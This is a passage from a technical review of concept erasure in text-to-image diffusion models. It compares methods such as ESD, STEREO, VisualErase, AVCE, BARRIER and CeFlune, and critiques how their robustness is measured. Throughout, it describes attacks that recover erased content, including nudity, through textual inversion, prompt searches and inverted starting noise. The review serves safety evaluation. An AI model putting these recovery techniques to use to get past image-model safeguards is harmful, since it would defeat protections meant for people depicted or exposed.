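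The overlap can't come from the text encoder alone. Flux's text encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the original five targets, yet after ESD erased dogs, cats or castles from Flux, the model preserved only 36% to 41% of their neighbours, compared with at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Shared features are a well-supported explanation for the damage to neighbours, but the evidence that they also help the target survive erasure is indirect. It is mainly that related prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack, can still bring back a horse.

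### Seventeen ways to remove nudity

If concepts survive because the edits are too weak, stronger edits might remove them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) examined the side effects of such edits by comparing 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each edited to remove nudity. They counted how many of 200 I2P prompts no longer produced nudity. They also measured how well each version could draw scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog", using a benchmark with eight categories that include colour, counting and position. To test the I2P prompts without the nudity, they had ChatGPT rewrite them, turning "a naked man" into "a man", and checked whether the pictures matched the new prompts.

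These are 13 of the 17 versions. The middle columns give the change from the unedited model in per cent:

| Version | Nudity removed (%) | Composed scenes | Harmless rewrites | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | −2.9 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 | −36.6 | 18.8 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 | −9.2 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 18.2 |
| Receler | 95.0 | −6.7 | −4.0 | 18.2 |
| RECE | 97.5 | −5.1 | −12.1 | 17.8 |
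| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | −14.7 | 18.3 |
| ResAlign, utility version | 100 | −2.8 | −11.4 | 18.5 |
| ResAlign, safety version | 100 | −5.7 | −41.4 | 18.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | −64.5 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100 | −48.2 | −74.4 | 23.0 |
| Scissorhands (SHS) | 100 | −63.2 | −80.6 | 49.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | −92.7 | 73.1 |

In the bottom rows, complete erasure seems to come with a severe loss of other abilities. EraseDiff never generates nudity on these prompts, but it generates almost nothing else that a prompt describes. At the other extreme, SPM keeps the model's abilities intact, but nudity still appears for 41% of prompts.

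The results between these extremes don't show the "consistent trade-off" that Komaei Koma and colleagues describe. MACE removes less nudity than RECE and loses three times as much of its compositional score. Across all 17 versions, the rank correlation between nudity removed and score lost, calculated from the published tables, is only about 0.33. ACE and the utility version of ResAlign suppress nearly all nudity with almost no loss on composed scenes.

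These two exceptions do lose performance on prompts closer to the erased concept. On the harmless rewrites, which mostly differ from the originals in a word or two, ACE loses 14.7% and ResAlign 11.4%. The composed scenes would not reveal this kind of damage, because subjects like a banana and a dog have little to do with nudity. FID reveals even less. AdvUnlearn's FID is within a point of the unedited model's 17.9, although AdvUnlearn has lost more than a third of its compositional score.

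Small differences in the table mean little. UCE's score for shapes rose by 15.8% after it erased nudity, which is very likely noise. The largest average loss was for the position of objects in the picture, but the unedited model scores only 0.117 there, so even a small drop is a large percentage change. Losses also depend on the benchmark. AdvUnlearn lost 36.6% on the first test of composition but 10.2% on a second, GenEval.

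The study also did not try to recover nudity from the edited models. UCE looks excellent in this experiment, but the same group's black-box search brought nudity back for 99% of starting prompts. ACE and ResAlign may hold up better, but this experiment does not show that they are robust exceptions to the trade-off.

### Harmless companions of the target

Erasure can also remove things that appear alongside the target. Kim and colleagues studied one such companion for each of three targets: people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style, and fresh water for tench. They prompted each erased model for the companion and had CLIP compare each picture with the companion's name and 80 unrelated object names. The retention score is the share of pictures that best matched the companion's name.

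The table shows this score next to the recovery rate (%) achieved with a word learned by textual inversion. A dash means the comparison did not include that model.

| Method | People kept | Nudity recovered | Stars kept | Van Gogh recovered | Fresh water kept | Tench recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.97 | 56.8 | 0.89 | 64.4 | 0.95 | 98.0 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 53.4 | 0.77 | 13.2 | 0.83 | 94.8 |
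| MACE | 0.95 | 61.8 | 0.05 | 52.4 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 65.5 | 0.76 | 57.0 | 0.66 | 95.2 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 27.3 | 0.75 | 12.4 | 0.95 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 19.6 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 11.1 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.97 | 0.4 |

STEREO fits the idea of a trade-off, since it resists textual inversion well but loses the companions. AdvUnlearn on nudity and MACE on Van Gogh's style do not fit, because they lost companions without gaining protection from this attack. After AdvUnlearn erased nudity, the model passed the test for people only 36% of the time, and a learned word still brought nudity back in 65.5% of cases. MACE lost nearly all the stars, and Van Gogh's style was still easy to recover.

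ESD's formula suggests one way for companions to disappear. Pictures of nudity contain people, so suppose the word "nudity" changes the noise prediction by $n+h$, where $n$ stands for nakedness and $h$ for a human figure. ESD trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,(n+h),$$

which moves away from people as well as nakedness. Shared weights could then carry the effect over to the prompt "a person". Kim and colleagues suggest a related cause, that CLIP places concepts that occur together in overlapping regions of its embedding space. They don't test either explanation directly.

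Their method, ReCARE, is designed to subtract $n$ without $h$. It collects words that match pictures of the target and discards those that are too close to the target or unrelated to it. One part of the loss keeps the model's predictions for the remaining words unchanged. Another moves its predictions for inputs that evoke the target towards the original prediction for the remaining words, minus an estimated direction for the target.

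Filtering the word list improved both sides of the supposed trade-off. ReCARE's score for people rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and the share of cases in which textual inversion recovered nudity fell from 27.1% to 11.1%. But ReCARE trains on embeddings found by textual inversion, so this test resembles its training, and the other two attacks in the study also work through text.

The retention score also calls for some caution. It agreed well with human counts of the companions (a correlation of 0.905). When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, they reported that the methods ranked in much the same order. Yet AdvUnlearn has the highest score in their table, 0.80, while they call it the weakest in their text. Either the table contains an error or the score depends on which model is used to compute it. ReCARE scored 0.40 with SigLIP, not far below the unedited model's 0.47.

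### Is the trade-off a law?

Wang and colleagues argue that it is, and offer a proof. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt produces the target after erasure. Let $\gamma$ bound how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts, on average. $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. Their result is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

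To lower the probability of a horse from nearly 1 to $\varepsilon$, an edit must move the horse's activations by at least about $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If donkeys share those activations, the edit moves them for donkeys too.

However, the inequality limits only how far activations move, not how much the picture is damaged. A donkey's activations could shift while the picture remains just as recognizable as a donkey, because the constant $L$ sets a maximum, but no minimum, on how much the output changes for a given movement. The main conclusion, that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero, therefore means only that some activations for other concepts have to change.

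The formula also has a gap between its two sides, because the coefficient $\kappa$ is a fraction of the horse's region while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for every other concept. Suppose 80% of the horse's region overlaps only with donkeys, which are one of 100 other concepts. At most 1% of the other prompts then lie in the shared region, so moving that region need not move the average by 80% of the horse's displacement. The full proof relies on an additional regularity assumption, which would have to rule out cases like this.

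The measured movements rise with overlap. STEREO moved the neighbours of castles by 75.9 and those of the four animals by 233 to 257. The movement is roughly proportional to $\kappa$, but the animals' values are so close together that this is little more than a comparison of two points.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives another proof that erasure has unavoidable side effects, because a model of limited capacity uses the same weights for many prompts. This is a good reason to expect some side effects, but it doesn't show that they are large. The paper also proves that an erased concept cannot return in combination with another, but the proof assumes that the concepts are disentangled, which the experiments on neighbours call into question.

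One version of the trade-off seems unavoidable. If a model follows every harmless description, and one of them describes the target, the model will draw the target. An edit can prevent this only by making the model worse at following descriptions or at drawing some of the target's parts. This applies to Mario and to tigers, but less clearly to a stranger's face, which no ordinary description fully specifies.

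The much larger losses in the experiments are mostly due to current methods. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SalUn and TRUST erase about equally well, but TRUST preserves 18 points more of the neighbouring concepts. In the same tests, SLD with strong guidance produced the target from indirect prompts 0.5% of the time and preserved 58.8% of neighbours, compared with 3.5% and 18.0% for STEREO. Even EraseDiff doesn't always collapse, since Kim and colleagues used it to erase tench with an FID of 12.6 and a score of 0.93 for fresh water.

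For most targets, more robust erasure tends to damage other concepts because they share features with the target. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) warns that optimising for robustness alone makes this damage worse. The size of the trade-off for a well-designed method is unknown, because the versions that seem to avoid it have faced only text-based recovery tests, or none, in these comparisons. Increasing the strength of an existing method is unlikely to work well, since AdvUnlearn and MACE show that a model can lose the ability to generate people or stars while the target remains recoverable.

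## What would show robust erasure, and do the newest methods pass?

Several methods from 2026 try to change what a model can draw, not only how it responds to text. Their developers report recovery rates near zero on some tests, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on choices the tester makes before the test.

### What to fix in advance

A tester should settle six things before running any attack:

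- The access: whether the attacker can only submit prompts, or can also choose the starting noise, read the weights or train them.
- The information about the target that the attacker brings, such as a description, example pictures or the original model.
- The budget: how many images and search steps each case gets, and whether one success among many attempts counts.
- The negative control: a model that never learned the target, attacked in the same way with the same budget.
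- The judge: who or what decides whether the target is in the image, and how often that judge errs on pictures from edited models.
- The checks on everything else: harmless scenes with several objects, concepts close to the target, and a decision about which of those neighbours should disappear too.

The number of pictures tested also matters. Many of these tests use 50 per target. If none of the 50 shows the target, the true recovery rate could still be about 6%, since a 6% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50}\approx 0.05$).

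In *RUB*, a benchmark for several kinds of vision model, Xuan and Li (2025) assume a worst-case attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning and knows which samples the model was supposed to forget. For text-to-image models, they record how often an attack succeeds and how many steps it needs.

They also used a negative control, a model retrained without the erased class, though only for image classifiers. After SalUn had removed a class from a model trained on CIFAR-100, the model still labelled 4.1% of that class's pictures correctly. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range raised this to 61.6%. The retrained model stayed at 0% under the same attack, so the attack cannot make just any model give the correct label.

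A classifier can pass this control more easily than an image generator could. A classifier retrained without a class learns never to use that label, whatever the picture shows. A generator has no single output to suppress in this way, so it wouldn't necessarily score zero as the classifier did.

Xuan and Li define robust unlearning as matching a model retrained without the target and also resisting every possible input. For generators, these two demands can conflict. If the retrained model can still assemble the target from a description, or reproduce a picture of it from carefully chosen noise, then an erased model that matches it perfectly will not resist those inputs. A more workable standard is that the target should be no easier to produce with the erased model than with the retrained one.

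### What two existing suites cover

M-ErasureBench, Weng's benchmark, tests erasure against text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted starting noise. It runs the last two both with and without access to the erased model's weights, for five scenarios in total. Existing methods did well against text prompts, but with learned embeddings or inverted noise and access to the weights, the erased concept came back in more than 90% of cases. Inversion can rebuild an image even through a random network, so the result for inverted noise shows that the model can produce the concept, but not that it had retained it.

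The same work proposes a defence called IRECE, which uses cross-attention to find where the target is forming in an image and disturbs the latent there during sampling. It can be added to an existing method without retraining. Like SLD, it suits a hosted service better than a public release.

A library from Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, varies the method instead. It runs twelve methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and SAFREE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SLD uses a closely related version). Nine metrics cover four areas:

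| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Plain erasure | Recovery rate on I2P |
| Resistance to attack | Recovery rates under Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D |
| Image quality | FID, CLIP score, and TIFA, which checks whether a picture contains what its prompt describes |
| Retained concepts | ERR, which combines erasure and retention, and UA-IRA, which uses prompts supplied by the tester |

TIFA is useful here because it can reveal damage to composed scenes that FID misses. But all three attacks work through text. The library's common interface takes prompts and returns images, so it would need changes to support a test that supplies its own starting noise. The library can store attack prompts on disk to save computation, but if a tester reuses prompts found against one model to attack another, the resulting success rate will probably understate the second model's vulnerability.

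Mansi and colleagues put their scores on a public leaderboard. In the paper, they report only that the nudity results show "significant accuracy-quality trade-offs" across the twelve methods. Neither suite includes further training of the erased model, which was the most informative test of whether a concept had survived.

### VisualErase: changing where a picture leads

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on pairs of pictures, in which one shows the target and the other is an edited copy without it. To make the copies, the researchers turned Van Gogh-style pictures into realistic ones with the same layout, replaced Taylor Swift's face in photographs with a different one, and added clothes to nudes. They used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh (ten edited versions of each of 100 pictures), 50 for Swift and 109 for nudity.

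Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of the edited one. Training adds noise to the original, giving $z_t=\alpha_tz^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and asks for the noise prediction that would make the edited picture the clean result:

$$\epsilon_t^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_tz^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\big(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

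The right-hand form shows that the model learns to treat the difference between the two pictures, such as Van Gogh's brushwork, as noise to remove. The model trains towards this target twice at every step, once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. A further loss keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

Here are some of the recovery rates, in per cent:

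| Target and attack | Unedited model | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Van Gogh, textual inversion | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Van Gogh, TINA+ | 76 | 46 | 0 |
| Swift, UnlearnDiffAtk | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Swift, textual inversion | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Swift, TINA+ | 100 | 94 | 6 |

Xiang and colleagues inspected the four images that made up the 8% and found no recognisable trace of Swift. Erasing Van Gogh's style also had little effect on image quality. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.6 to 26.5, and FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7.

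TINA+'s recovery rates had hardly varied between earlier erasure methods. VisualErase shows that a working model can fail to reproduce the supplied pictures.

However, the same team designed TINA+, and VisualErase's training resembles that attack. TINA+ starts from a picture of the target and runs the model with an empty prompt, while VisualErase trains on noisy pictures of the target with an empty prompt. An ablation on Van Gogh's style shows the connection. TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time when VisualErase used only the loss for the picture's prompt, but only 2% of the time when it used only the loss for the empty prompt. VisualErase didn't train on the attack's outputs, but the paper doesn't say whether the pictures used in the TINA+ test were kept out of training. This matters most for Swift, where there were only 50 training pictures and 50 test cases.

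Robustness also depended on which weights the team trained. When they applied the full method only to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention, the weights that UCE edits, TINA+ still recovered the style 46% of the time. Training all the cross-attention weights reduced this to 2%, and training the self-attention weights as well reduced it to zero.

A zero from TINA+ doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of Van Gogh. To turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic picture, the network must respond to his brushwork differently from other textures. A model never trained on his work would not have learned to do this, so VisualErase could score lower than a proper negative control. VisualErase seems to redirect the picture instead of the prompt. Briefly training the model on a few of his paintings would be a good test of how firmly that redirection holds, but the paper doesn't test further training,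 complex scenes, or erasing several targets at once.

### When the judge decides the result

For nudity, VisualErase's score depends on who judges the pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged clothed people, armour and blurred shapes. They replaced it with a rule that combines its confidence with two questions to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for judging unsafe images. The rule counts only recognisable explicit anatomy. The two judges give very different recovery rates, in per cent:

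| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk: NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk: new rule | TINA+: NudeNet | TINA+: new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 76.1 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 39.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 25.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

VisualErase resists TINA+ far better than the other methods under both judges. Against searched prompts, it does slightly worse than STEREO and AdvUnlearn under NudeNet, but all three are at or near zero under the new rule.

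The team set the rule's thresholds on 83 labelled images. On those images it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed explicit nudity, so it probably understates recovery somewhat. It also counts blurring as successful suppression, and VisualErase sometimes generates its own blur over a body. That may satisfy an operator, but a model that produces a naked body with a blurred patch can still generate naked bodies.

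The same judge should decide when a prompt search stops and whether it succeeded. If the search stops as soon as NudeNet reports nudity, a false alarm will end it early. The stricter rule will then count the search as a failure, even though a longer search might have succeeded.

The problem extends beyond nudity. Xiang and colleagues don't report recovery rates for tench because the usual ImageNet classifier often labels fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. This casts some doubt on the tench results in other studies that use the same kind of classifier.

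### AVCE: training with an audit in mind

In the first of AVCE's three stages, Deng and colleagues search for embeddings that are far from the embedding of the target's name but still make the model behave as if the prompt contained that name. They run ten searches per concept and combine the embeddings from the successful ones into a single point, the anchor, placed in the direction those embeddings have most in common.

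Next they edit the attention layers without training. In cross-attention, a least-squares edit like UCE's sends the anchor to the output for an empty prompt. In self-attention, they estimate which internal features mark the target's location in the image and shrink the response to them:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,(I+\kappa\,\Sigma)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises those features and $\kappa$ sets the strength. For a single feature vector of length 1 and $\kappa=1$, the layer's response in that direction halves, and its response in perpendicular directions doesn't change.

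In the last stage, AVCE trains the cross-attention and self-attention layers in turn. When it trains self-attention, it temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights and trains the model to predict the same noise for the target's name as for an empty prompt. This is meant to make the erasure hold even if someone restores the link to the text.

After AVCE erased ten objects from SDXL, three prompt searches recovered them in 14.5% to 17.2% of cases, compared with 68.2% to 80.4% after erasure with STEREO. When AVCE erased nudity, detections of exposed body parts on the I2P benchmark fell from 694 to 77. The next best method, AdvUnlearn, left 236.

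The main evaluation is an audit that bypasses the prompt. The original model generates an image of the target, the tester adds noise up to 60% of the schedule, and the erased model denoises it with an empty prompt. A classifier's confidence that the target was present averaged 0.18 for AVCE and 0.62 for STEREO, the best of the older methods. The table gives no score for the unedited SDXL, so it doesn't show how high the confidence would be without erasure.

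The audit's other score is hard to interpret. The appendix defines it as the similarity between the output and the picture of the target, which should be low after a successful erasure. But the paper treats high values as good and reports 0.82 for AVCE, so either the definition or the scoring direction must be wrong. The team also averages the audit's results over six guidance scales. As described, the scale should make no difference, because the audit uses an empty prompt, which makes both predictions in the guidance formula the same.

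Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they use the audit's signal during erasure. The audit isn't part of the training losses, so training doesn't guarantee a good score, but the score still isn't independent evidence. They list their reliance on one audit and three prompt-level attacks among their limitations. They didn't test an attack adapted to the anchor or recovery through fine-tuning.

### BARRIER: a bound on side effects

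The mathematical guarantee in *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) concerns what the model keeps rather than what it erases. The method records a layer's activations for the target and finds the few directions in which they vary most. Along each direction, it marks the range that contains the middle 90% of the values. The update may act freely in this range, but the method penalises changes to the layer's output in the protected ranges on either side.

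Interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges instead of single numbers, covers every point in a protected range at once. If an update changes the output by $\Delta W\,z$ for an activation $z$, and the extreme values of that change over the range are $\ell$ and $u$, then

$$\|\Delta W\,z\|^2\le\|\ell\|^2+\|u\|^2$$

for every $z$ in the range. Suppose there is one direction, the protected range runs from 1 to 5, and the update changes the output by $0.1z$. The extremes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the bound is $0.01+0.25=0.26$, and the largest squared change is indeed just below it, at 0.25. UCE protects a list of chosen points, whereas this bound also covers everything between them.

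The example also shows that restricting a linear update on both sides restricts it even more in the middle, where the erasure has to happen. The method measures $z$ from the target's average activation, so the range for erasure lies around zero. Between $-1$ and 1, an update of $0.1z$ changes the output by at most 0.1, less than it does in the protected range. Miksa and colleagues recognise this trade-off between protection and erasure, and the weight of the penalty sets the balance.

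On Stable Diffusion 1.4, BARRIER reduced nudity detections on I2P from 743 to 17, while FID rose from 14.1 to 16.6. On Flux, it reduced them only from 605 to 171, and FID rose from 21.3 to 31.1. The attack tests on Stable Diffusion gave these recovery rates for nudity, in per cent:

| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.2 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 86.3 |
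| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| BARRIER | 3.2 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |

The result for textual inversion is impressive for a method that doesn't train against attacks, but prompts found by search still succeed more than a third of the time. All three attacks work through text. The ethics statement says the guarantees don't cover whether the target concept is gone.

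### CeFlune: choosing the layers to edit

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CeFlune, a method based on brain imaging studies that compare activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune records how each linear layer responds throughout generation, once with the target's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then trains only the layers whose two sequences of responses show no significant correlation, using a loss based on ESD's reversed guidance. For parachutes, it trained six layers, about 1% of the model's parameters.

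The same paper introduces an attack, IVO, that adjusts the starting noise. It begins with noise inverted from a picture of the target and changes it so that the erased model's predictions resemble the original's. Together with RECALL, which uses altered images as prompts, it proved much harder to resist than the text attacks. These are average recovery rates over six concepts, in per cent:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO | Mean of five attacks |
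|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.5 | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 52.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.7 | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 30.1 |
| STEREO | 2.9 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 28.1 |
| CeFlune | 0.0 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 23.7 |

(The mean includes P4D, which recovered little from any of the four.)

CeFlune has the lowest mean attack success rate of the nine methods in the full comparison, but the most effective attack, which an attacker would choose, succeeds against it 45% of the time. IVO also favors the attacker, because it uses the original model and five pictures of the target, produces 30 candidates per prompt, and counts a success if the detector finds the target in any of them.

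Erasing five targets together lowered the share of images without the target from 96.2% to 83.9%, and to 65.0% for nudity. Localising the edit didn't prevent the usual difficulty of erasing several targets at once.

### Who has tested these methods?

The results for VisualErase, AVCE, BARRIER and CeFlune all come from the teams that developed these methods. None of the four is among the twelve methods in eval-unlearn, and each paper's main comparisons leave out the other three.

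This matters because methods have often looked weaker when other people tested them later. STEREO looked nearly immune to textual inversion, but proved vulnerable when researchers attacked through the starting noise instead. Two of the four defences, VisualErase and CeFlune, come from teams that designed one of the attacks used to test them. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it means the designers knew about that attack in advance. It would be informative to test VisualErase with IVO, test AVCE and CeFlune with TINA+, and train all of them on a few pictures of the target, with a model that never learned the target as the control.

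### Could a proof or a cleaner dataset settle the matter?

None of the methods discussed here comes with a proof that the target is gone. Such a proof would have to bound the chance that the model produces the target, over every prompt, embedding and starting noise. It would also need an exact definition of what counts as, for example, a picture of a church, which in practice would mean trusting a classifier.

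Interval arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs at once, but its bounds get looser with each calculation. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x-x$ is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns a range from $-1$ to 1. Miksa and colleagues avoid this by bounding each layer separately. Carrying the bounds through a whole network and 50 sampling steps would probably make them too loose to rule anything out.

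The alternative is to keep the target out of the training data. Mansi and colleagues describe retraining on curated data as expensive and often ineffective, because models can combine what they have learned to produce things that were not in the data. This second objection is stronger for targets that can be described in ordinary words, such as Mario, than for a private person's face.

Filters also miss some pictures. If a dataset contained ten million explicit pictures and a filter caught 99% of them, 100,000 would remain, far more than DreamBooth needs to teach a model something new. And filtering can't stop someone from adding the concept later by training the released model on their own pictures.

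Within those limits, filtering the training data has an advantage over erasure. A model that was never trained on a particular face has no learned likeness for an attacker to recover, so whatever an attack produces must come from the attacker or from the model's general abilities.
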